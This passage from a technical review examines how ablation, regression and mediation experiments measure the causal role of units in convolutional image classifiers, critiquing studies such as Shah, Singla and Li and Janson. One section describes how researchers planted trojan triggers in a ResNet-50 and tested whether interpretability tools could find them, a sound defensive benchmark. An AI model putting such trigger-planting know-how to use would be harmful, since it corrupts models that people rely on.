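When runs remove filters independently, a filter's fitted weight is the average output of the runs that keep it minus the average output of the runs that remove it. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), which applies random masks to patches of very large images, calculates this difference directly and also fits a regression. Suppose each run removes each filter with 10% probability, and the score is 1 if either filter A or filter B is present and 0 otherwise. The score is always 1 when A is present and averages 0.9 when A is missing, because B is still present 90% of the time. A's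 weight is therefore 0.1. If the score is 1 only when both filters are present, it averages 0.9 with A and 0 without it, so A's weight is 0.9.

| Network | Effect of removing one filter | Predicted at 10% | Predicted at 50% | Effect of removing both | Predicted at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either filter is enough | 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Both filters are needed | −1 | −0.9 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.8 |

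The regression thus assigns some effect to a redundant filter, which removing that filter alone would not show, but it badly underestimates the loss from removing both filters. When both filters are needed, it counts the same loss almost twice.

The weights also depend on the share of filters removed. As that share approaches zero, each weight approaches the effect of removing that filter alone. At 50%, each weight is the filter's Banzhaf value, its average effect over all combinations of the other filters, which in this example equals its Shapley value. In the ResNet-50, each weight measures a filter's effect in a network that has lost about 1,100 others, so removing a filter with a large weight from the intact network may have little effect.

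The results of Shah and colleagues fit this account. For the ResNet-18, they fitted weights with 10% of the filters removed. The correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.70 when they tested those weights with 12.5% of the filters removed, and to 0.68 with 15% removed. When they halved channels instead of removing them, the correlation stayed above 0.75 for most shares of channels between 1% and 40%. Smaller changes leave more of the later ReLUs in the same state, so the effects of those changes are more likely to add up.

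The correlation is also a limited test because it ignores scale. Predictions of −1, −2 and −3 for true effects of −10, −20 and −30 would have a correlation of 1. Each prediction for the ResNet-50 also sums the weights of more than 1,100 missing filters, so it can be accurate even if many of those weights are wrong. Comparing the weights with the measured effects of removing single filters would show how far the two differ.

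### Removing filters that the regression selects

Shah and colleagues came closer to testing individual weights when they used them to make a ResNet-50 "forget" the ImageNet class "chain-link fence". They scored each filter by taking the difference between its average weight on ten images of the class and its average on 50 random images, then dividing by the standard error of that difference. Removing the eight filters with the highest scores lowered accuracy on the class from 66% to 20% and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. Removing 15 filters for each of three other classes had a similar result.

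The regression therefore identifies filters that matter much more to one class than to most others. But Shah and colleagues don't report results for choosing the eight filters by their single-removal effects, so it is unclear whether the extra runs were needed to find such filters.

They also concluded that when the method corrects individual mistakes, it mainly removes filters from late layers. As an example, they report that more than 25% of the removed filters came from the last convolutional layers of the three blocks in the final stage. But these layers contain 6,144 of the 22,720 filters, or 27%, so choosing filters at random would give about the same share.

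### Follow-up work

*Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) applied the same linear approximation to image generators. *ProxySPEX* (2025) replaced the linear equation with boosted decision trees, which allow a component's effect to depend on which others are missing. In one test on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the components were attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. The researchers removed random sets of heads, recorded accuracy on 120 history questions, fitted the trees to the results, and used them to choose which heads to keep. The reduced model was consistently more accurate on the other 111 questions than one whose heads were chosen with a linear fit.

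Interactions between heads accounted for more of the fitted effect in deeper layers, especially interactions within a layer. This may not hold for convolutional networks. In a ResNet, for example, a linear fit to a logit should work best in the last convolutional layer, where the effects are exactly additive. A more flexible model also doesn't always predict more accurately. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) found that a linear estimator predicted the effects of removing image regions as accurately as deeper networks did.

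Other researchers have compared scores that take little compute with real interventions in language models, with mixed results. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) computed scores from a model's internal structure and compared them with 156 real removals. Within each layer, the rank correlations were 0.86 and 0.90 for the two types of connection tested. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) found that predictions based on gradients gave the right sign for an ablation effect far more often than predictions based on probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. But in *reward-lens* (2026), a study of models that score the answers of other language models, a component's direct contribution to the score poorly predicted the effect of disrupting that component, with an average rank correlation of −0.26 for one model.

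None of these studies repeats the held-out test on a newer convolutional classifier, so the correlations of 0.74 and 0.65 that Shah and colleagues found are still the main evidence on how well a linear fit predicts the effect of removing several components at once in such networks.

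## How much of a diagnosis passes through units that encode a concept

*Using Causal Analysis for Conceptual Deep Learning Explanation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) applies mediation analysis in its original sense to a chest X-ray classifier. The treatment is a change to the X-ray that reverses the classifier's diagnosis, whereas most of the experiments so far change the network and keep the image the same. The mediators are groups of hidden units that respond to features radiologists write about, such as the outline of the heart.

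The classifier is a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with four "dense blocks". Within a block, every layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers, but the next block receives only the block's final output. The images come from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of several hundred thousand chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. Singla and colleagues studied three diagnoses: cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and edema (fluid within them). They repeated the analysis at the ends of the second, third and fourth blocks.

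### Finding the units for a concept

A concept here is a finding that radiologists mention in their reports, such as a "blunt costophrenic angle", where fluid has filled the sharp corner between the diaphragm and the chest wall. A rule-based program read the reports and marked each concept as present, absent, or uncertain/unmentioned.

For each concept, Singla and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts from a layer's values whether the concept is present. The fit minimises

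cross-entropy + λ Σ_j |β_j|,

where β_j is the weight for unit j. The second term, known as the lasso penalty, pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. The units whose weights are not zero become the concept's units.

The regressions predicted concepts best from the end of the third block. Singla and colleagues also mapped where some of the units were most active. Several units for the blunt costophrenic angle were active in the lower lungs, where that angle lies, and the units for the cardiac silhouette were active over different parts of the heart and its border.

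### Passing part of the change through

Singla and colleagues produced the changed X-ray with a generative adversarial network, which is an image generator trained against a second network that is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. Given an X-ray x, the generator returns a similar X-ray x′ for which the classifier gives the opposite output.

Write V(x) for the values of a concept's units on x, R(x) for the values of all the other units at the same depth, and g for the rest of the network. The probability of the diagnosis is then f(x) = g(V(x), R(x)). The effects are

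total effect = E[ f(x′) / f(x) − 1 ],

direct effect = E[ g(V(x), R(x′)) / f(x) − 1 ],

indirect effect = E[ g(V(x′), R(x)) / f(x) − 1 ].

These effects are proportional changes, as in the language-model study by Vig and colleagues. Suppose the classifier assigns cardiomegaly a probability of 0.9 for an X-ray and 0.03 for an altered version of it. If copying only the activations of the heart-size units from the altered run into the original run lowers the probability to 0.6, the total effect is −0.97 and the indirect effect is −0.33, so these units account for about a third of the change.

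Singla and colleagues rank concepts by the indirect effect rather than by its share of the total effect. Within one diagnosis, both rankings are the same because the total effect is the same for every concept.

The paper reports total effects of 0.97 for cardiomegaly, 0.89 for pleural effusion and 0.96 for edema, and presents these high values as confirmation that the altered images reverse the decision. By the formula, however, +0.97 would mean that the probability nearly doubles on average, while a rise from 0.2 to 0.8 would give +3. The paper doesn't state the direction of the change, but the values make more sense as falls of 89% to 97%, with the minus sign left out, on X-rays that the classifier initially labeled as diseased.

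When the share is measured in probabilities, it depends on which image is the starting point. Suppose the logit falls from 5 to −3 and a concept's units carry exactly half of that fall, bringing it to 1. The full change takes the probability from 0.993 to 0.047, but the units bring it only to 0.73, which is 28% of the change. If the healthy image is the starting point instead, the same units raise the logit from −3 to 1 and account for 72% of the change in probability. Measured on the logit, the share is one half in both directions.

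### The rankings and their tests

For all concepts, the indirect effects were largest at the end of the third block. Singla and colleagues conclude that the units there played a significant role in carrying the change. But the blocks form a chain, so the full output of each block carries the entire effect, as in the encoders that Roy and colleagues tested. The differences between blocks must therefore come from which units the regressions selected, and how many.

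The number of units per concept could also distort the ranking of concepts. The fourth block ends in 1,024 channels, whose contributions to the logit add up, so a random tenth of them would account for a tenth of the change in the logit on average. Even if units were assigned to concepts at random, a concept with 200 units would account for ten times as much of the change as one with 20, on average. The paper does not give the number of units for each concept.

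The rankings appear as bar charts, and the text names none of the top concepts. It states that these concepts match the features clinicians associate with each diagnosis. For cardiomegaly, the usual sign is a heart wider than half the chest, and for pleural effusion it is a blunt costophrenic angle. Signs of edema include enlarged vessels in the upper lungs and hazy patches around the centre of the chest.

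Agreement with clinicians makes the ranking plausible. But a classifier may rely on things no clinician would use, and a correct ranking would then look wrong. Singla and colleagues made three further comparisons.

Replacing each concept's units with randomly selected ones gave a low indirect effect. This check is the most useful of the three because it shows that the regression finds units that carry more of the change than arbitrary ones do, provided the random groups were as large as the groups they replaced. The paper doesn't give the random groups' sizes.

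They also ranked the concepts with TCAV, an older method that finds a direction in a layer for each concept and measures how sensitive the class score is to a small step in that direction. Both methods ranked the same ten concepts highest, in a different order, and had the same top three with minor differences. The text doesn't state how many concepts there were to choose from, so it's hard to judge how impressive this agreement is. Singla and colleagues introduced mediation analysis because methods like TCAV measure correlations, but it produced almost the same list, which weakens the case for using it.

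Finally, they trained a decision tree to imitate the classifier using only the concept regressions' outputs, starting with the top-ranked concepts and adding more. The tree's recall, the share of positive cases it finds, first rose and then fell. This experiment tests whether the top concepts predict the diagnosis, not whether their units cause it. If blunt angles and pleural fluid usually occur together, the tree can use either, even if the classifier depends on only one. Recall also doesn't measure false alarms. Adding the concepts in TCAV's order or a random order would have shown whether the ranking by indirect effect mattered.

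### What the generator changes

An indirect effect is specific to one change to the image. Suppose the cardiomegaly score depends on both heart size and enlarged arteries. A generator that shrinks the heart and leaves the arteries alone could reverse the decision, and the artery units would then have an indirect effect of zero. For the same classifier, another generator might shrink the arteries more than the heart and give the artery units a larger indirect effect than the heart units.

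*Explaining the Black-box Smoothly* (Singla, Eslami and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version of the generator. Its training rewards realistic images, the requested probability from the classifier, and faithful reconstruction. Reconstruction is faithful if the generator reproduces the X-ray when given its original probability and can turn an altered image back into the original. No term directly penalises the difference between the original and the altered image. The generator could therefore add fluid whenever it enlarges a heart, and remove the fluid on the way back, without penalty. If the cardiomegaly score depended on fluid, the fluid units would then receive part of the indirect effect.

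The altered images moved the probability by more than 0.8 in 91% of cases for cardiomegaly, 97% for pleural effusion and 98% for edema. Images from CycleGAN, a generator trained without the classifier, did so in only 43%, 49% and 57% of cases, although they were more realistic. The altered images also showed the expected changes in the heart's width relative to the chest and in the appearance of the costophrenic angle. Doctors look at both features, but these measurements don't rule out other changes that affect the classifier.

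It does make some other changes. A detector found a pacemaker in only 52% of the altered versions of X-rays in which it had originally found one. For other hardware the figure was 63%. Detector error may explain part of the loss, since the detector's accuracy was about 80%. Singla (2022) reports in the doctoral thesis *Deep Learning for Medical Imaging* that objects such as pacemakers had minimal importance for the classifier's decisions, which suggests that losing them had little influence on the effects.

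Edema is harder because, as Singla acknowledges, a generator that adds it to a healthy X-ray changes several concepts at once. The thesis also notes that the images are only 256 × 256 pixels, which limits fine detail. Small findings are a problem for other generators too. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, a 2025 preliminary study of chest X-rays, found that its method worked better for large abnormalities such as cardiomegaly and tended to fail for smaller ones such as atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung).

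The generator can also produce a copy of the X-ray with the original probability. Using this copy as the starting point, instead of the real X-ray, would be an easy way to remove one source of error. Any blurring or missing wires common to both generated images would cancel out, leaving only the changes that come with the new diagnosis.

### Do the units encode only that concept?

A regression can predict a concept from units that respond to something else that usually accompanies it. This is a high risk here because some concepts are nearly the same as the diagnosis. Reports that mention an enlarged cardiac silhouette will mostly be reports of cardiomegaly, so a unit that responds to whatever the network treats as cardiomegaly would help to predict the concept and would also carry much of the change in the diagnosis. The ranking would then show that units related to cardiomegaly affect the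 cardiomegaly score, which would explain little about how the network reaches that score.

Singla and colleagues tested how well the regressions predict the concepts, and their maps show that the units are active in sensible places. Neither test distinguishes a concept from whatever usually occurs with it. One could fit the regression for "enlarged cardiac silhouette" only on X-rays to which the classifier gives similar probabilities of cardiomegaly, so that units that respond to the diagnosis would no longer help predict the concept.

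In a later experiment, Rountree and colleagues compared two bird classifiers that recognise species through named attributes. Both predicted the attributes accurately (99.6% and 97.7%), but the attributes influenced their outputs differently. When the researchers set each attribute to "absent" in turn, attributes that the bird really had accounted for 91.3% of the changes in output in one classifier and only 41.6% in the other.

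Sharing is a separate difficulty. Singla and colleagues note that the same unit can be relevant to several concepts, and label the units in their maps with the two most important ones. All five units shown for the cardiac silhouette have a second concept:

| Unit | Second concept |
|---|---|
| 551 | Enlarged arteries |
| 772 | Heart size |
| 779 | Hilar opacity (a dense area where the vessels enter the lung) |
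| 783 | Pleural fluid |
| 827 | Heart size |

If unit 783 alone carried 30% of the change in a diagnosis, that 30% would count toward both the cardiac silhouette and pleural fluid, even if the classifier used the unit only to detect fluid. So the indirect effects of different concepts can't be added up, and two concepts may rank side by side because of one unit. Singla and colleagues do not report testing this. They could have repeated the ranking with the shared units left at their original values, then copied the shared units alone. If a concept's effect disappeared in the first run, its rank would have come from units it shares with other concepts.

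### Carrying a change and being needed for a prediction

A unit can carry none of the change between two images and still be needed for the prediction, as in the earlier example of a dog on grass and on sand. If the generator shrinks only the heart in a chest X-ray, this could be true of units that respond to the edges of the chest.

Suppose the cardiomegaly logit is p + q − r − 5, where p responds to the edges of the chest, q to a wide heart and r to clear lung beside the heart. The logit is 3 on the original X-ray and −4 on the altered one.

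| Unit | Value on original | Value on altered image | Change carried | Effect of removal, original | Effect of removal, altered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p (chest edges) | 4 | 4 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| q (wide heart) | 4 | 0 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| r (clear lung) | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 | +3 |

Removing p on the original X-ray lowers the logit as much as removing q does, but none of the change passes through p. Almost half of it passes through unit r, even though removing r on the original X-ray has no effect because r is already zero there.

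The two measurements differ only in the replacement value. If a unit has weight v to the logit and its value changes from a to a′, it carries v(a′ − a), while removing it changes the logit by −va. The two amounts are equal when a′ is zero, as for q. Mediation is better for explaining why two X-rays receive different diagnoses, and ablation for finding what the diagnosis of one X-ray depends on. Singla and colleagues did not set the concept units to zero, so we can't tell from their ranking which concepts the classifier needs.

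### Related designs from 2025 and 2026

No study from these two years seems to have repeated this experiment on a convolutional classifier, with a generated image as the treatment and the classifier's hidden units as mediators, but recent studies use parts of the design.

Rountree and colleagues avoid the image generator in two control tasks, a car-racing game and simulated flight. They pair similar real inputs that differ in one concept, such as "left" and "right" on the race track. They then mix the two inputs' concept values and measure how the output changes as each concept switches from one input's value to the other's. The values come from real inputs, so generator errors can't affect them, although paired inputs may also differ in ways the labels don't record. The same approach might work for X-rays, with pairs of patients who differ in one reported finding. It was not possible for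 the bird classifier because its attribute labels are the same for every bird of a species and the dataset has too few images that differ in just one attribute.

*Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, a 2025 paper on image generators, calculates direct and indirect effects between attributes of the pictured subject. An attribute can change the image directly or by changing another attribute first. The mediators are attributes, not hidden units, but such a generator could help with edema because it could change one attribute while holding the others fixed.

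However, generated images may not always be the best intervention. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, a 2026 study of models that answer questions about X-rays, compared ways of removing a finding from the image. Blacking out a rectangle around the finding gave a stronger signal of which findings mattered than editing the image with a generator. That signal isn't necessarily more accurate, because a black rectangle also hides healthy tissue and doesn't resemble anything in a normal X-ray.

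## What the studies share, where they differ, and how to check an effect

Almost all experiments so far change part of a trained network, leave the rest unchanged, and compare the output before and after, but they differ in nearly everything else.

| Study | Part changed | New value | Outcome | Averaged over | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmad and colleagues | A unit's connections to chosen units | Zero or a fraction of the weight | Logit | Images of one class | None |
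| Veit and colleagues | A residual block's filters | Zero | Overall error | All test images | Same deletion in a plain network |
| Zhang and colleagues | A layer's weights | Initial or new random weights | Overall error | All test images | Networks trained without the blocks |
| Morcos and colleagues | One unit | Zero | Loss | All test images | Less selective units |
| Zhou and colleagues | One unit | Zero | Overall and class accuracy | Validation images | Random directions |
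| Bau and colleagues | One or more units | Zero | Balanced accuracy on one class | That class against the rest | Ranking and testing on different images |
| Debbi | One filter | Removed | Probability | Nothing (single images) | None |
| Chouman and colleagues | Eight filters | Zero | Class accuracy | Correctly classified images of the class | Random filters |
| Melander and colleagues | Top channels of a mode | Removed | Class accuracy | Images of the class | Another class; channels chosen by activation |
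| Shu | Channels in a set order | Removed | Probability | Images of one class | 50 random orders |
| Narendra and colleagues | A channel's norm in a fitted copy | Zero | The copy's accuracy | All images | None |
| Shah and colleagues | Random sets of filters | Zero weights | Lead of the correct class, in logits | Nothing (one equation per image) | Predictions for new removals |
| Singla and colleagues | A concept's units | Values on an altered X-ray | Probability | X-rays | Random units |

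Because of these differences, two studies can rank the same filter differently and both be right. Take filters A and B in the last layer of a ten-class network, where each logit is a weighted sum of the filters' average outputs. A's average output is 10 on every image, and it adds 10 to every logit. B's is 4 on images of dogs and 0 on all others, and its weight is 2 for the dog logit and 0 for the rest. On photographs of dogs, setting A to zero lowers the dog logit by 10, and setting B to zero lowers it by 8. A study that measures logits, as Ahmad and colleagues do, would therefore rank A first. A study that measures probabilities, as Debbi does, would find no effect of A, because removing A lowers all ten logits equally.

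The ranking also depends on the replacement value. Setting each filter to its mean over all ten classes leaves A at 10 and the dog logit unchanged, but it lowers B to 0.4 and the logit by 7.2. A contributes more to the dog logit, but only B helps distinguish dogs from the other classes.

### Zero, mean and resampled values

Zero is the usual replacement value, and it is often reasonable after a ReLU. A channel that responds to beds is close to zero on most photographs of waterfalls, so the next layer received such values many times in training. Zero is more of a problem for channels that are never zero, because the next layer did not receive that value from them in training.

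Suppose channel a has the value 8 on half of all images and 12 on the other half. A later unit computes h = ReLU(6 − a), which is zero on every image throughout training. A weight gets no gradient when its input is zero, so training never changes the weight from h to the output, which keeps its random starting value, say 5. The output is y = a + 5h, which equals 8 or 12. Setting a to zero raises h to 6 and y to 30. Removing channel a therefore raises the output, even though a normally adds to it, because h takes a value it never had in training.

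The table compares three replacements for a. The last column is the average squared difference from the original output.

| Replacement for a | Output | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 30 | 404 |
| Value on a randomly chosen image | 8 or 12 | 8 |
| Mean (10) | 10 | 4 |

Replacing a channel's value with its mean or with its value from another image also has weaknesses. If a channel is 10 on images with stripes and 0 on the rest, and half the images have stripes, its mean is 5, a value it never takes. Using a value from another image avoids this problem, but that value may contradict the other channels, for example by adding a zebra's stripes to a spaniel.

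Batch normalization, like a leftover bias, can keep a channel nonzero after its filter's weights are set to zero, because it subtracts a stored mean and divides by a stored spread. If the mean is −2 and the spread is 1, a zero from the filter becomes 2 at every position, unless the learned scale and shift change it. The ReLU passes the 2 on. Shah and colleagues zeroed weights, and ResNets normally have batch normalization, so some of their removed filters may have become constant channels. Chouman and colleagues avoided this by zeroing the channel after the ReLU.

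### Choosing the least harmful constant

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component can do damage. Deletion removes what the component conveyed about the particular input. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the network treat the input as a different one, or as something unlike anything it was trained on. In the example, spoofing causes most of the jump from 8 to 30.

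To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, Li and Janson replace the component's value with the constant that does the least damage,

a* = argmin_a E[ L( M(x; A = a), M(x) ) ],

where M(x) is the network's normal output, M(x; A = a) is its output with component A fixed at a, and L is the loss between the two. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average. A randomly drawn value is a mixture of constants, and each of them does at least as much damage as the best one. In practice, Li and Janson start from the mean and search by gradient descent, so they find a good constant but not necessarily the best.

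They tested this on GPT-2-small, a language model, with sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives an apple to someone. The model should supply "John". They replaced the outputs of attention heads and of the larger processing blocks between them, one at a time. For the median component, the table's middle column gives the loss under the optimal constant as a percentage of the loss under each replacement. The last column compares each ranking of components with the ranking from a counterfactual replacement, which uses the component's value on the same sentence with different names.

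| Replacement | Optimal loss as a share of this loss | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Value on another input | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, then, zeroing caused about nine times as much loss as the optimal constant. The correlation of 0.590 matters more because it means zeroing also changes which components look important. Agreement with the counterfactual supports the optimal constant only indirectly because, as Li and Janson point out, a counterfactual value still depends on the input and may contain useful information about it.

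The gap may be smaller in convolutional classifiers, since zero is an ordinary value for many channels after a ReLU. None of the studies in the first table compared zero with a fitted constant. Ahmad and colleagues weakened connections as well as cutting them, and Shah and colleagues halved channel values. Both approaches vary the strength of the intervention but still move values towards zero. Singla and colleagues used counterfactual values from an altered X-ray. Li and Janson also note that Neuron Shapley replaced units with their means while Bau and colleagues used zero, so the choice of replacement could partly explain differences between those two studies' results.

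*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate components, has since used optimal ablation for language models. It fits each constant on training examples for up to 1,000 steps, stopping early if the loss on separate validation examples no longer improves. Early stopping protects against a constant that works only on the examples used to fit it.

For effects on one class, the images used to fit the constant matter just as much. Suppose filter B is the only dog detector and has the value 4 on every dog. If the constant is fitted only on photographs of dogs, the best constant is 4, and replacing B's value with it has no effect, because the constant carries the information that the image shows a dog. Fitting the constant, or computing the mean, on images of all classes avoids this.

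The problem is larger in tests that keep a few channels and remove the rest, because almost every channel the later layers receive is set to its replacement value. Andrade (2025) pruned an image classifier down to a small circuit for each category and found that pruning could shift the overall level of activity. To correct this, Andrade refit only the bias of each circuit's output unit. On 30 new images per category, the circuits reached an average accuracy of 47.5%, compared with 52.3% for the whole network. Scoring the same circuits with the original bias would show how much of the apparent damage from pruning comes from a shift in activity that refitting the bias can correct.

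### Blacked-out patches

The clearest evidence of this problem in a convolutional network comes from removing pixels rather than channels. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) removed 16 × 16 patches from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They blacked out the patches for a ResNet-50 but left them out of the input for a vision transformer of similar size, which processes an image as a set of separate patches.

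As more patches were blacked out, the ResNet increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet's new predictions were mostly unrelated to its original ones. The transformer kept its predictions much longer, and when they changed, the new class was usually similar to the original.

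This comparison changes both the network and the method of removal, so it can't separate their effects. Jain and colleagues also retrained the ResNet with half of the patches blacked out at random, and its predictions then changed far less. The architecture and the black patches were the same as before, so the lack of training on black patches must have caused much of the original damage.

Unfamiliar inputs also made a standard check on explanations unreliable. LIME scores image regions by switching them on and off. When the switched-off regions were filled with eight different colours, LIME's top regions for the ResNet agreed across colours hardly more than random regions would. Jain and colleagues then removed the top regions and counted how many predictions changed. For the original ResNet, the count was almost the same whether the regions came from its own explanation, the explanation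 for another training run, the transformer's explanation or chance. After retraining, removing the regions chosen by the network's own explanation changed the most predictions.

The equivalent for channels is to train with random channels set to zero, as Zhou and colleagues did with channel dropout. Removing a conv5 unit then hurt its worst-hit class less than in a network trained without it. Each class may have depended less on any single unit, or, as Jain and colleagues' result suggests, the next layer may have adapted to zeros. Replacing the units with their means in both networks would help separate these explanations. If the difference between the networks disappeared, the second would be more likely. Either way, retraining produces a new network, and effects measured in it may not hold in the original.

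### Networks with a planted trigger

A method that locates components is easier to trust if it can find something already known to be there. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers, known as trojans, in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Four were pictures pasted into an image, four were styles such as elephant skin applied to the whole image, and four were ordinary objects. For one trigger, they pasted a smiley emoji into one training image in 3,000, changed the label to "bullfrog" and trained the network for two more rounds. The network then classified 95.8% of validation images containing the emoji as bullfrogs, and 30.8% of images containing forks, one of the object triggers, as cicadas. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

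Casper and colleagues first tested 16 heatmap methods on images that contained a pasted trigger, and most struggled to highlight the trigger better than a simple edge detector. They then tested nine methods for synthesizing or finding images that produce a chosen output. For each method, they asked 100 people to pick the trigger from eight options. People averaged no more than 50% correct with any single method, compared with 12.5% for guessing. In *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), which used the same benchmark, a new version of one of these methods set a record. The team behind it also identified all four of the network's additional secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

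Two of the nine methods began by locating units. Casper and colleagues doubled the value of each neuron in the second-to-last layer, one at a time, and kept the ten that raised the target class's logit most on average. Pictures synthesized for these ten neurons helped people less than those synthesized for the class's own output. Casper and colleagues suggest that a trigger usually acts through several neurons together, and that many of the chosen neurons respond to features unrelated to the trigger.

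The failure may also be due to the images they used to measure the doubling effect, which were ordinary validation images with no pasted smiley emoji. A neuron that responds only to the emoji would be zero on these images, and doubling zero changes nothing. The ranking would instead favour neurons for features of real bullfrogs, such as wet skin. Removing the emoji neuron would also change nothing, so an ablation study on ordinary photographs can miss the units behind a planted trigger, however many images it includes.

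The benchmark tests whether people can name the trigger, not whether they can find the units that respond to it. Casper and colleagues chose the trigger, but training determined which units would detect it, so there is no correct list of units to compare with. One can still test a proposed list by removing its units. If the emoji's success rate fell from 95.8% to nearly zero while accuracy on clean images hardly changed, the list would contain units that the trigger depends on. It could still omit backup units or include irrelevant ones.

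A network with hand-set weights does have a correct list. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, three search methods failed a test on such a network, an OR gate. Ahmad and colleagues ran neither kind of test on their graphs, and Chouman and colleagues ran neither on their filters. A test on LeNet would be easy. One could train the network to answer "7" whenever a white square appears in the corner, run Algorithm 1 for the digit 7 on images of other digits with the square, and check whether masking the critical units restores the correct answers.

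Success on such a test would be encouraging but limited evidence. Casper and colleagues warn that networks learn planted triggers unusually strongly, so real faults may be harder to find. They also don't treat failure on the benchmark as strong evidence that a tool is useless.

### Other images and other training runs

According to the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a component that appears responsible for a behaviour on one set of inputs may have a negligible effect on another. The simplest check is to choose components on one set of images and measure their effects on a second. This also removes the bias that comes from using the same images to select components and estimate their effects. Suppose a unit's true mean effect is −0.5 logits, with a standard error of 0.3. Its measured effect is negative and significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level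 only if it is below −0.59, so any measurement that meets this criterion exaggerates the effect.

Bau and colleagues used separate images for ranking and testing, as did Ahmad and colleagues in their masking experiment. *Certified Circuits* (2026) uses a harder test on ResNet-101. It finds a class's channels on ImageNet, sets all the others to zero, and measures accuracy on that class, including on four collections of unusual or degraded images. A group of channels that works only on typical photographs should have low accuracy on those four collections.

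However, a repeatable effect may not be specific to one task or class. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) removed each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small and measured the effect on a copying task. The ranking of heads was nearly identical on two separate sets of examples (correlation 0.974). The five heads chosen on the first set also had larger effects on the second than almost any of 1,000 random groups (p = 0.001). But there was only weak evidence that, compared with random heads, they mattered more for copying than for arithmetic (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker in a repeat with 500 examples (p = 0.274). Similarly, a classifier's channels could have a reliable effect on dogs and a similar effect on cats. Melander and colleagues tested for this by measuring accuracy on a second class, while Ahmad and colleagues measured only the class whose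 units they masked.

The same paper warns that accuracy can hide effects both when the correct class starts with a large lead, as it may have on the images Chouman and colleagues used, and when the network already fails at the task, because its accuracy can't fall further.

Retraining a model can show whether a result depends on one training run, which testing it on new images can't. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) retrained a small attention model from 20 random starts, and every copy reached at least 99.9% test accuracy. It then compared two methods of choosing parts to prune. The methods chose the same parts and tied in some copies but disagreed in others. If the researchers had used only one copy, they might have concluded that the choice of method made no difference.

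Channel numbers don't correspond between retrained copies of a network, so one would instead compare quantities such as the number of units whose removal lowers a class's accuracy by over 10 points, or the largest effect in each layer. Leavitt and Morcos, Zhou and colleagues, and Roy and colleagues all tested networks from several training runs. Ahmad and colleagues report no retrained copies. Chouman and colleagues used three seeds, but these produced different random filters for the same network, not retrained copies.

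### Many tests and small effects

Testing many units produces false positives, as in LeNet, and larger networks produce many more. ResNet18 has about 3,900 channels in its main convolutional layers. If none of them affected a class, testing each at the 5% level would produce about 195 significant results, half of them negative and so wrongly labelled critical. Over 1,000 classes, there would be nearly 100,000 of these wrong labels. A Bonferroni correction for one class would raise the threshold from about 2 standard errors to 4.4, which would exclude almost all false positives but also many small real effects.

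A list of critical units can tolerate a few mistakes, so controlling the false discovery rate is often a better choice. This is the expected share of false positives among the selected units. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

p_k ≤ 0.05 · k / m,

and selects the first k units. For the 84 fc2 units of LeNet, the smallest p-value would have to be at most 0.0006 for a list of one, but for a list of 13, the thirteenth smallest only has to be at most 0.0077. On average, no more than 5% of the selected units should then be false positives. The guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a certain way, which may not hold for units that respond to the same images.

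Ahmad and colleagues describe no correction for multiple comparisons, either for their 226 LeNet units or for their larger networks. Chouman and colleagues used a Bonferroni correction for GPT-2, which left one of their effects no longer significant. Before running those experiments, they also recorded encrypted fingerprints of their predictions so that nobody could change the predictions afterwards. They describe neither precaution for the image classifier.

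Statistical significance, even after correction, doesn't show whether an effect is large enough to matter. Suppose one channel has a mean effect of −0.02 logits with a standard error of 0.0067, and another has −0.9 with a standard error of 0.3. Both means are three standard errors below zero and have the same p-value. Their 95% intervals are roughly −0.033 to −0.007 and −1.5 to −0.3. If the correct class typically leads by 4 logits, the first channel accounts for 0.5% of that lead and the second for over 22%. If papers reported the mean and interval for every channel, readers could see this difference and apply their own threshold.

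Thresholds matter for groups of units too. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* notes that small changes to a cut-off can produce a different structure. In *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, removing the top 10% of neurons by weight did lasting damage to both ResNets, but that damage came from a narrow band around the top 0.1%. The networks recovered almost fully from losing any other band in the top 10%. If the study had reported only the result for the top 10%, about a hundred times too many neurons would have looked irreplaceable.

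Zhou and colleagues, Bau and colleagues, and Chouman and colleagues all report how much accuracy falls, so readers can judge the size of an effect. Ahmad and colleagues leave the size of most effects unclear, and Debbi sets no minimum effect size for calling a filter causal.
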